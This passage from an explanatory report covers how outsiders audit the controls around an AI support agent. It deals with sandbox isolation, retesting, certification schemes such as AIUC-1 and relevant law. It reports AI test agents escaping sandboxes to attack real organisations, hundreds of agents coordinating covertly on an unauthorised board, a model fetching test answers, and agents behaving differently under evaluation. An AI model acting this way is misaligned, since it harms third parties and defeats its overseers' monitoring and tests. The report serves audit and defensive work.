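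Neither kind of sample can reveal a lie that left no trace in the records, such as a double charge that a customer invented and nobody detected. To measure how often reviewers catch such lies, the auditor has to plant false claims. If reviewers approved 3 of 30 planted claims, the estimated miss rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval of 3.5% to 25.6%. The shop should tell reviewers that such tests happen, without saying when, and shouldn't use the results to punish individuals, or they may start rejecting honest customers to be safe.

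The approval mechanism needs its own test, because even a careful reviewer can't prevent a request from being changed after approval or an approval from being reused. On the copy, the auditor gets a $150 refund approved, changes the amount to $950 before it runs, and checks whether the system pays the $950. The auditor also tries to use one approval twice.

### What an auditor can learn at each level of access

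| Access | What the auditor can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs alone | Whether a particular ticket produces a refund, message or command | Which control stopped a failed attack, if any did; routes nobody tried; last month's behaviour |
| Also configuration and logs | Rules, thresholds, modes, changes and recorded decisions | Actions that left no record; code that ignores a setting |
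| Also source code and internal staff | Checks that the code skips or always passes; emergency procedures and informal habits | Well-planned deception; attacks nobody has thought of |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to query a system and observe its outputs as the minimum for an audit, because this gives concrete evidence about the specific system. An auditor who only read the shop's policy would not know whether the gateway enforced it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a rigorous audit needs more than outputs. Access to a model's internal workings permits stronger attacks, and access to code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results helps auditors choose better tests. The two positions are compatible because query access can be necessary for any audit without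 being sufficient for a rigorous one.

Both works are about auditing AI models. The model's internal values matter less for the support agent, because its controls sit outside the model and the shop probably rents the model anyway. An auditor would probably gain most from access to the configuration and logs. Anyone who reads the first refund rule can see that it doesn't limit the total, but an auditor who can only file tickets might never think of splitting a large refund into small ones. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) likewise warns that under some access restrictions, auditors can assess only what a policy intends, not whether it works.

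By reading the source code and interviewing staff, the auditor can find faults that aren't visible in the settings. Reading the code would be a quick way to find faults like the trust checks that always returned "true" in Microsoft's two incidents. Staff might mention that they switch off the approval queue during the December rush, which no document would record. The auditor still has to confirm that the running software matches the code, for example by comparing digests. If the gateway is a vendor's hosted service, the shop may have no source code to show, and the auditor has to state this in the report.

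Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the first level, auditors have a few weeks or months and rely heavily on the company's own statements. They can find obvious faults, but not gaps between documents and practice. At the second, they spend months gathering direct evidence and can catch negligence and selective reporting. They still assume the parts they sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The top two levels are meant to detect concealment, but Brundage and colleagues don't consider either feasible yet.

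The programme for the support agent is closest to the second level, though much smaller in scale. Its conclusions would therefore depend on the shop's honesty about whatever the auditor didn't sample.

### Confidentiality, cost and exposed weaknesses

A shop may refuse auditors access because its logs contain customers' data and its fraud rules are secret. Companies considering a merger face the same difficulty but still inspect each other's records. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing their methods, such as "clean rooms", isolated environments in which a restricted team examines confidential material. Auditors can also work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, divide the material so that no one person has all of it, and accept penalties for leaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts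 to address the same problem for the most capable models, which should be a harder case than a shop's refund rules.

If the organisation being audited withholds evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditing standards already allow. For example, if the organisation won't show the history of its settings, the auditor shouldn't say that the controls worked throughout the audit period.

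The auditor has reason to keep its attack texts secret, because the company being audited could tune its guard model to block those texts and do better in the next audit without being any safer. But the company needs the successful attacks to repair the faults. One compromise is for the auditor to hand over the attacks that worked and keep the others for the next audit.

The cost could be a serious obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a first-level audit of a company that develops frontier models would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. A shop with one agent and four tools needs far less, but hiring two skilled attackers for a few weeks could still cost more than the fraud it prevents.

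Running the steps in order saves some of this money. The first four are cheap, and a failure in any of them should pause the audit, because there is no point in hiring attackers while the gateway is in log-only mode. Removing a tool the agent doesn't need saves the cost of testing it. Customers of the same vendor could also share an audit of the policy engine and pay separately only for the audit of their own rules, credentials and reviewers. If the agent can't refund more than $10 to anyone, the shop could reasonably skip the hired attackers and rely on the daily payment records.

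The last objection is that a report of weaknesses helps attackers. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and relevant executives and publish a summary, with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. The auditor can also give the shop time to repair a fault before details circulate. The summary should still disclose any unrepaired fault, because an insurer will otherwise assume there is none. If even a general description would help an attacker, the shop can lower its refund limits until the repair is ready.

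### Testing without harming anyone

The auditor's own tests can cause damage if they reach real systems. This happened several times in 2026, in tests of how well AI models could attack computer networks.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet through the test environment of Irregular, an outside testing company, and broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that they did.

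In four of those runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real domain. The model took credentials from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so that it was available. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

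OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also exploited a real website from Irregular's environment. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The incidents were hard to detect because the logs of such tests are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make. The Record notes in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that Irregular didn't give the total number of incidents.

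The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. According to OpenAI, the agents' instructions listed the networks they could attack and some they couldn't, but didn't cover how they could use the internet. The test began on July 25, and unusual data transfers alerted AISI's security team on July 28. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. It ended the tests, isolated the affected environments and, as Pinsent Masons reports, disabled access to the models for all users later that day.

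Even a correct configuration can fail. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from another test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Poor isolation can also spoil a test's result without harming anyone outside it. ComplexDiscovery describes a test in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fetched the answers from GitHub because the list of permitted sites was too broad.

The support agent is less dangerous than a model with orders to break into a network. But an automated attacker with 500 attempts will try strange things, and the agent under attack may have a shell. The 2026 cases suggest these conditions for the shop's tests:

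- The copy can reach only the hosts it needs. METR, which evaluates AI models, has a strict setting that requires exact host names and refuses wildcards, and a test can't grant itself internet access.
- Before every run, a script inside the copy tries to reach a server that the auditor owns but hasn't put on the list. The run starts only if this fails and a connection to a permitted host succeeds. Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape* reports that Anthropic has added pre-run escape checks.
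- Fictional companies use names that nobody can register, such as those ending in ".test". A test message to badexample.com could reach a stranger, so the copy's mail server stores messages instead of sending them.
- Credentials work only on the copy, and the payment account can't move real money.
- The instructions to attackers and agents state what is in and out of scope. The prompts in Irregular's tests show why the auditor can't rely on instructions to isolate anything.
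- Someone watches the network during the run and can stop it.

The test run should stop automatically if the copy of the system contacts an unlisted address, real customer data appears, an agent uses a credential that the auditor didn't issue, or the monitoring fails. The auditor then preserves the logs, revokes the test credentials and tells anyone affected. The few harmless tests on the live system need a separate agreement that lists each action, when it will happen and who can halt it.

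SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* notes that security testers already put targets, exclusions and stop conditions into contracts. It suggests buyers also ask whether a tester that discovers in three months that its setup was faulty could tell which customers' runs were affected. The auditor can answer that question only by keeping a record of the versions and settings used in every run.

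### How long a finding lasts

Brundage and colleagues say that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each certification state the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes materially. They admit that nobody has agreed on how large a change has to be to count as material. For the support agent, the shop and the auditor can agree on that threshold in advance.

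| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model or model version | Adaptive attacks, legitimate tickets |
| System prompt or tool description | Adaptive attacks, legitimate tickets |
| Tool added or altered | Inventory, coverage, policy, attacks that use the tool |
| Policy | Solver comparison with the old rules, known denials, attacks on anything newly allowed |
| Credential | What it can reach, and any new route that it opens |
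| Control version, threshold or mode | Known denials, behaviour after an error, coverage, a sample of attacks |
| Reviewers' instructions or workload | Planted false claims |

Some retests are quick. If Cedar's analysis shows that a new policy allows nothing the old one denied, the auditor doesn't need to attack the rules again, though the shop should check that legitimate refunds still go through. A new model takes longer to retest because attacks that failed on the old one may work on it.

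The shop can automate several checks between audits:

- Every hour, a script requests a harmless forbidden action and confirms both the denial and the absence of an effect.
- Another script compares the digests of the policy, prompt, tool descriptions and control software with the approved ones, and raises an alarm if the gateway stops enforcing.
- Every night, the shop matches refunds in the payment provider's records with decisions and approvals in its own.
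- The shop also tracks new credentials, the number of requests per reviewer and the share that each reviewer approves.

These checks would have detected the nine-day period in log-only mode within about an hour of its start, but they can't discover a new kind of attack. An audit opinion therefore needs an expiry date even if nothing in the shop changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest annual or semi-annual reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance. Six months seems reasonable for the support agent, although no study establishes the right interval. A newly published attack on the shop's guard model would be a reason to retest sooner.

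### A specimen opinion

Brundage and colleagues list what an audit report should contain, including its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They would also let the company correct factual errors in a draft and would record its replies. A short opinion for the support agent, with invented results, might read:

> This opinion covers refunds, messages and shell commands by the shop's support agent, as configured on September 30, 2026, and the agent's operation from April 1 to that date. It excludes attacks by employees and the content of replies to customers. The auditor examined the policy, settings, logs and the shop's own code, and interviewed four members of staff. The auditor did not have the hosted gateway's source code and assumed that the shop did not deliberately conceal anything. The level of assurance is moderate. The controls are adequately designed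 to prevent shell commands and messages to outside addresses. They are also adequately designed for refunds, except that the $100 limit on refunds without approval applies to each customer account, so an attacker with several accounts can exceed it. One of 20 attacks, each with up to 50 tickets, did so (95% interval 0.9% to 23.6%). The controls operated as designed, except from August 11 to 19, when the gateway recorded denials without enforcing them. The auditor compared the gateway's log with the payment and mail records for those nine days and found no harmful action. The auditor also checked 59 approvals drawn at random from 2,400 and found none improper, which supports a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the share of improper approvals. The auditor recommends a single refund limit for all accounts that share a payment card, which the shop accepts and plans to introduce on October 31. This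 opinion expires on March 31, 2027. If the shop changes the model, prompt, tools, policy, credentials or controls before then, the affected conclusions lapse until the auditor has retested them.

The shop's planned repair is a policy change, so the conclusion about refunds will lapse on October 31. The shop should book the retest before it makes the change.

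## Who audits agent controls today, and what standards and laws require

A shop looking for someone to write such an opinion will find that people use "audit" for very different services. Certification bodies and accountants check how a company manages its systems, testers attack a particular product, and investigators reconstruct what happened at a developer or during an incident.

| Service | What outsiders examine | How often | Who does it | Who usually pays |
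|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's processes for managing AI | Every three years, with a shorter check each year | Certification body | The company |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Controls that the company describes, over a period of months | Usually every year | Accounting firm | The company |
| AIUC-1 certificate | A named agent and the safeguards around it | Audit every year, tests every three months | Approved auditor for the records, AIUC for the tests | The company that wants the certificate |
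| Incident investigation | Records of particular events | After the event | Whoever gets access | No standard arrangement |

### Certificates for the way a company works

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. At the shop, an auditor would look for someone responsible for the support agent, a written risk assessment, and records of who approved each policy change. The original refund rule, which let through twelve refunds of $90, could pass this audit, because the shop might have assessed the risk, written the rule and had the right manager sign it without anyone noticing that it set no limit on the total amount refunded.

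ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the areas where AI makes auditing harder. An auditor with expertise in these four areas may still have no experience attacking agents.

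SOC 2 is an accountant's report on the controls of a company that provides a service to others. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers their operating effectiveness, meaning whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. A Type II report could in principle reveal the nine days in August when the gateway was in log-only mode, but only if the shop had listed the gateway's enforcement as one of its controls, because the accountant tests the controls that the company describes.

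In practice, companies may not list controls of this kind. Zeltser, a security executive, says in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the scope of SOC 2 doesn't include risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection. A buyer who sees only the certificate's name can't tell whether such controls were listed. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded in August that Cursor, the maker of a coding agent, now lists AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001, a general security certificate and a SOC 2 Type II report. Cursor provides the certificates and reports on request, and a buyer would need them to see which agent, tools and settings each one covers.

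### A standard for agents

AIUC-1 is the closest existing scheme to the audit programme proposed above. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 with a plan to combine a standard, audits and liability insurance. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist drew a comparison with car crash testing, which he told Fortune (2025) is done by independent bodies rather than carmakers.

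The release of July 15, 2026 has 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. That month, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response reproduces the requirements and applies some to an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company behind the agent has to show how it authorises and validates tool calls, any limits on their rate or value, and its records of them. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its intended scope. The report gives the pass criteria, the findings, the repairs and the remaining risk.

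This is far more specific to agents than ISO/IEC 42001, and it combines evidence about settings with an actual test. But two certified agents can still have very different controls, because AIUC divides the measures under each requirement into those a company should take and those it may take. To prevent unauthorised actions, a company should restrict the agent to approved services and raise an alert when the agent goes beyond them. It may also use sandboxes and check each tool call against a policy before the call runs, which is the main job of a policy engine. In the refund example, AIUC treats human approval as an optional supplement.

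A company that buys and configures an agent might benefit most from a document that divides responsibilities between the vendor and the customer. AIUC-1 makes that document optional, so the company could buy a certified agent without receiving a statement of which settings it has to get right.

The 51 requirements do not include measuring what share of an agent's actions reaches a control. The logging requirement comes closest, but an action that bypasses the control may leave no entry in the control's log. A tester could discover the shop's unchecked shell tool while testing tool calls, but only if they thought to try it.

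AIUC-1 requires outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, an unofficial copy of that part of the standard, the company should keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence. Quarterly testing is more frequent than a yearly audit, but it can easily miss a temporary fault. A one-day test at a random point in the quarter would have about a one-in-ten chance of falling within the nine days in log-only mode.

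The requirement on adversarial testing mentions prompt injection, jailbreaks and simulated malicious tool calls. It sets no minimum budget for the attacker and doesn't require testers to revise an attack that fails. AiNews reports that certification involves more than 5,000 adversarial simulations. If none of 5,000 independent attacks succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.06%. But the simulations cover safety, reliability and data privacy as well as security, so only some of them attack the controls on tools. Simulations that resemble one another would provide even less evidence, and fixed ones would provide little evidence of how the controls hold against an attacker who adapts.

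OWASP has compared AIUC-1 with its own list of ten agentic risks in a crosswalk that matches each risk to AIUC's requirements and each requirement to the risks. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), published on May 25, reports eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements. It names five: agent identity, runtime containment, architectural monitoring, supply-chain attestation (proof of where components came from) and schema controls, which check that data has the expected form.

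The July release has optional provisions on at least three of these. A company "may" give each agent a cryptographically verifiable identity, run the agent's code in a sandbox, and check the format of data passing to and from tools. A certified agent could therefore lack all three. Runtime containment matters most for the support agent, because it has a shell tool.

The certificate's scope is another difficulty. Zeltser says that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor can decide what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. In its submission, AIUC proposes a definition of an "agentic system" that covers tools, permissions, human oversight and the environment in which the agent runs. AIUC also says that a vendor's certificate doesn't by itself show that a customer has configured a particular use properly. Because AIUC issues the certificates, its statement is good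 evidence that the shop shouldn't treat a vendor's AIUC-1 certificate as an audit of the shop's own refund rules.

AIUC also addresses how long a conclusion should last. It would count a change as material if the change could reasonably alter the risk, the effectiveness of a control or an earlier conclusion. Its examples include a new model, different approval thresholds, a new customer population and a newly discovered kind of attack. Someone still has to judge what a change could reasonably do, but the definition would clearly cover the shop's plan to replace its limit on each account with a single limit for accounts that share a payment card.

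### What investigators found after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, during a test of their ability to attack computer systems. On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security and signals-intelligence agency, said the test involved several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype.

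METR published a brief independent investigation on August 26, reporting that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Someone examining only the break-in at Hugging Face could hardly have discovered this coordination, because it took place among the agents. The finding gives anyone testing a multi-agent system a reason to check the isolation between agents as well as the barrier to the outside.

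METR's account of what the agents did is stronger evidence than its account of why they did it. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Investigators can count messages, but they have to infer motive from what the agents did and wrote. AIUC similarly says in its submission that financial institutions shouldn't treat a model's written reasoning as authoritative evidence, because that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. AIUC recommends records of tool calls, permissions, approvals and consequences instead.

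An investigation also starts only after somebody notices an event. METR's findings cover one episode involving one company's agents, so they can't be used to estimate how often such controls fail. After a suspicious refund, the shop could likewise have an outsider reconstruct the events from the ticket, the model's requests, the gateway's log and the payment records. The outsider could learn how the attacker got the money, but not how many other methods would have worked.

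### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay the firms that certify them, so an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the next contract to one who promises a quick result. Zeltser says offers of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2, and that the same pressure could affect how closely AIUC-1 auditors examine evidence.

A larger problem is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that qualify. In *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), Joe Sigman of the audit firm Schellman says that AIUC's staff also look for gaps in a company's controls before the tests and help the company fix them. The whole process typically takes four to eight weeks. This help gets faults repaired quickly, but AIUC then tests safeguards it helped create, and a bad result would reflect partly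 on its own advice.

Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He cites Zack Korman's argument that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses.

The reply has some merit, because an ordinary certification body doesn't pay when a system it certified fails. But the incentive depends on how many certified agents AIUC insures, how much of each loss it bears itself and which harms the policies cover. If a company buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC collects a fee and has no claims to pay. Losses may also appear years after AIUC collects its fees.

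Insurance can also make a certificate sound stronger than it is. *AIUC-1*, a glossary entry by the vendor Fini, says the insurance gives an agent's conformance a financial guarantee. An insurance policy promises to pay for certain losses on certain terms, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent meets the standard. AIUC itself says that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety.

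A vendor can have a similar conflict even when no certificate is involved. Microsoft used its own test generator, ASSERT, to compare fixes for a demonstration bank agent it had also built. It kept the original prompts unchanged throughout the comparison, which is a good safeguard against choosing tests that favour one fix, and separately reported results from 72 further multi-turn scenarios. But no one outside Microsoft chose the agent, the requirement or the fixes.

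Community bodies also depend on vendors. When OWASP announced its Agent Control Standard on September 2, 2026, it also welcomed four new sponsors, including the security companies F5 and WitnessAI. Sponsorship is a weaker conflict of interest than being paid by the company under audit, and OWASP has published gaps in someone else's standard. But a security vendor gains more from a list of missing controls than from advice to remove an agent's shell tool.

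A shortage of experienced auditors makes these problems harder to fix. Schellman was the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1. Sensiba announced a provisional accreditation while its first supervised audit was still under way. Buyers should ask whether the people who audited an agent had audited agents before. AIUC warns that relying on a small number of assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence", because an attack that one provider overlooks may work on every agent it has approved.

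Several remedies are possible, and each has a cost:

- Different organisations could write the standard, approve the auditors and run the tests. Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 already separates some of these roles, but slowly. The standard came out in December 2023, and the requirements for its auditors followed 19 months later. AIUC can revise its requirements several times a year, which matters when attacks change quickly.
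- An insurer or a large customer could choose the auditor. This would weaken the auditor's reason to please the company under examination, though the insurer or customer has interests of its own, and there are few auditors to choose from.
- Customers of the same product could pay for a joint audit. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance includes pooled audits of this kind. They would suit a shared policy engine, but would miss a mistake in one customer's refund rule.
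- Companies could publish their audit reports. They may fear that this would help attackers, and AIUC-1 pushes in the same direction, because one requirement is to limit the public release of technical details such as system configurations and performance metrics.

The last of these objections doesn't justify publishing only a badge, because the shop could publish something like the specimen opinion above and keep the attack texts private. A vendor that follows AIUC-1 strictly might decide that even this discloses too much, and might also decline to publish anything like Microsoft's page of known limitations.

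Until more reports are public, Zeltser recommends that buyers ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an AIUC-1 audit covered. They should also ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### What governments advise

On May 1, 2026, six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. It also recommends treating agent security as part of ordinary cyber security. The guidance is advisory and imposes no duties on companies.

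The agencies sort the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. In one scenario, similar to the shop's, an organisation connects an agent that sorts support tickets to another company's scheduling component, and an attacker takes over that component. The system checks the agent's permissions only at start-up, so the attacker can use account functions that should need a fresh check for each request. From there the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

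The shop could add a test based on that scenario to its audit. The tester starts a session, removes one of the agent's permissions while it is working, and then requests the action that needed it. If the action still takes effect, the system is using an old decision. A test that loads the correct policy before starting the agent would miss this fault.

In another scenario, an attacker misuses a procurement agent with access to financial systems, email and contracts. The actions run under the agent's trusted identity, so they look legitimate in the audit log. The shop should therefore record which employee's request and which ticket led to each refund, not just that the support agent made it.

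People could disagree about whether issuing refunds is a low-risk task. A single $40 refund matters little, but an agent with no refund limit can lose the shop a lot of money. To follow the agencies' advice to deploy incrementally, the shop could start by having the agent draft refunds for a person to issue, then let it issue refunds up to a small limit once there is evidence that the controls hold.

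The agencies also say that security tools for agents have gaps and that the relevant standards are immature. They warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. An agent that recognises a test could make the controls look better than they are, which is another reason to send forbidden calls directly to the gateway as well as through the model.

NIST publishes voluntary guidance, but a company can't obtain a NIST certificate for its agent's controls. The AI Risk Management Framework has no direct route to certification, and NIST's 2025 draft profile on AI and cybersecurity is also guidance. NIST also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose page it updated in April 2026.

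NIST's work still affects audits because other standards borrow from it. AIUC-1 suggests basing adversarial tests on NIST's classification of attacks on AI. The July release names the 2023 edition, although NIST published a newer one in March 2025, which AIUC cites elsewhere in the same submission. An auditor who builds a test plan from a named classification should check that it is the current edition.

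### What the law reaches

The European Union's AI Act can apply to a company that configures controls around someone else's model, depending on what the company uses the agent for. The Act lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use, but not handling refunds for a shop. If the shop built an agent to rank applicants and put it into service under its own name, the Act would treat the shop as the system's provider, even if another company supplied the model.

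The shop would then have to meet Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change how it behaves. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions. In practice, "appropriate" does not specify an attack budget or a maximum attack success rate for testing, so the shop would still have to write a claim like the ones in this report and defend the numbers.

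The EU AI Act requires providers of hiring systems to assess their own compliance, but not to use an outside auditor. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Article 55 places duties on the companies that develop general-purpose models. A developer might test its model thoroughly without knowing the shop's refund limit.

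Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, starting in 2028. A shop that connects one of those models to a refund tool is not a large frontier developer, so these audits would not cover it.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is even narrower. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the Associated Press describes it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and it places no obligation on the companies' customers.

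None of these measures requires the shop to have an outsider audit its support agent, but a business customer or an insurer can make an audit a condition of a contract. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has written guidelines that could supply the terms. Its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to check that companies offering AI applications have independent audits at least once every 12 months and assessments after significant changes, and to look for evidence that independent specialists have attacked the application. Its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to examine how companies that use other firms' AI assess their suppliers and monitor configuration. A contract based on these guidelines would still have to name the agent, the harms and the attacker's budget, because otherwise the shop could satisfy it with a certificate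 for something else.
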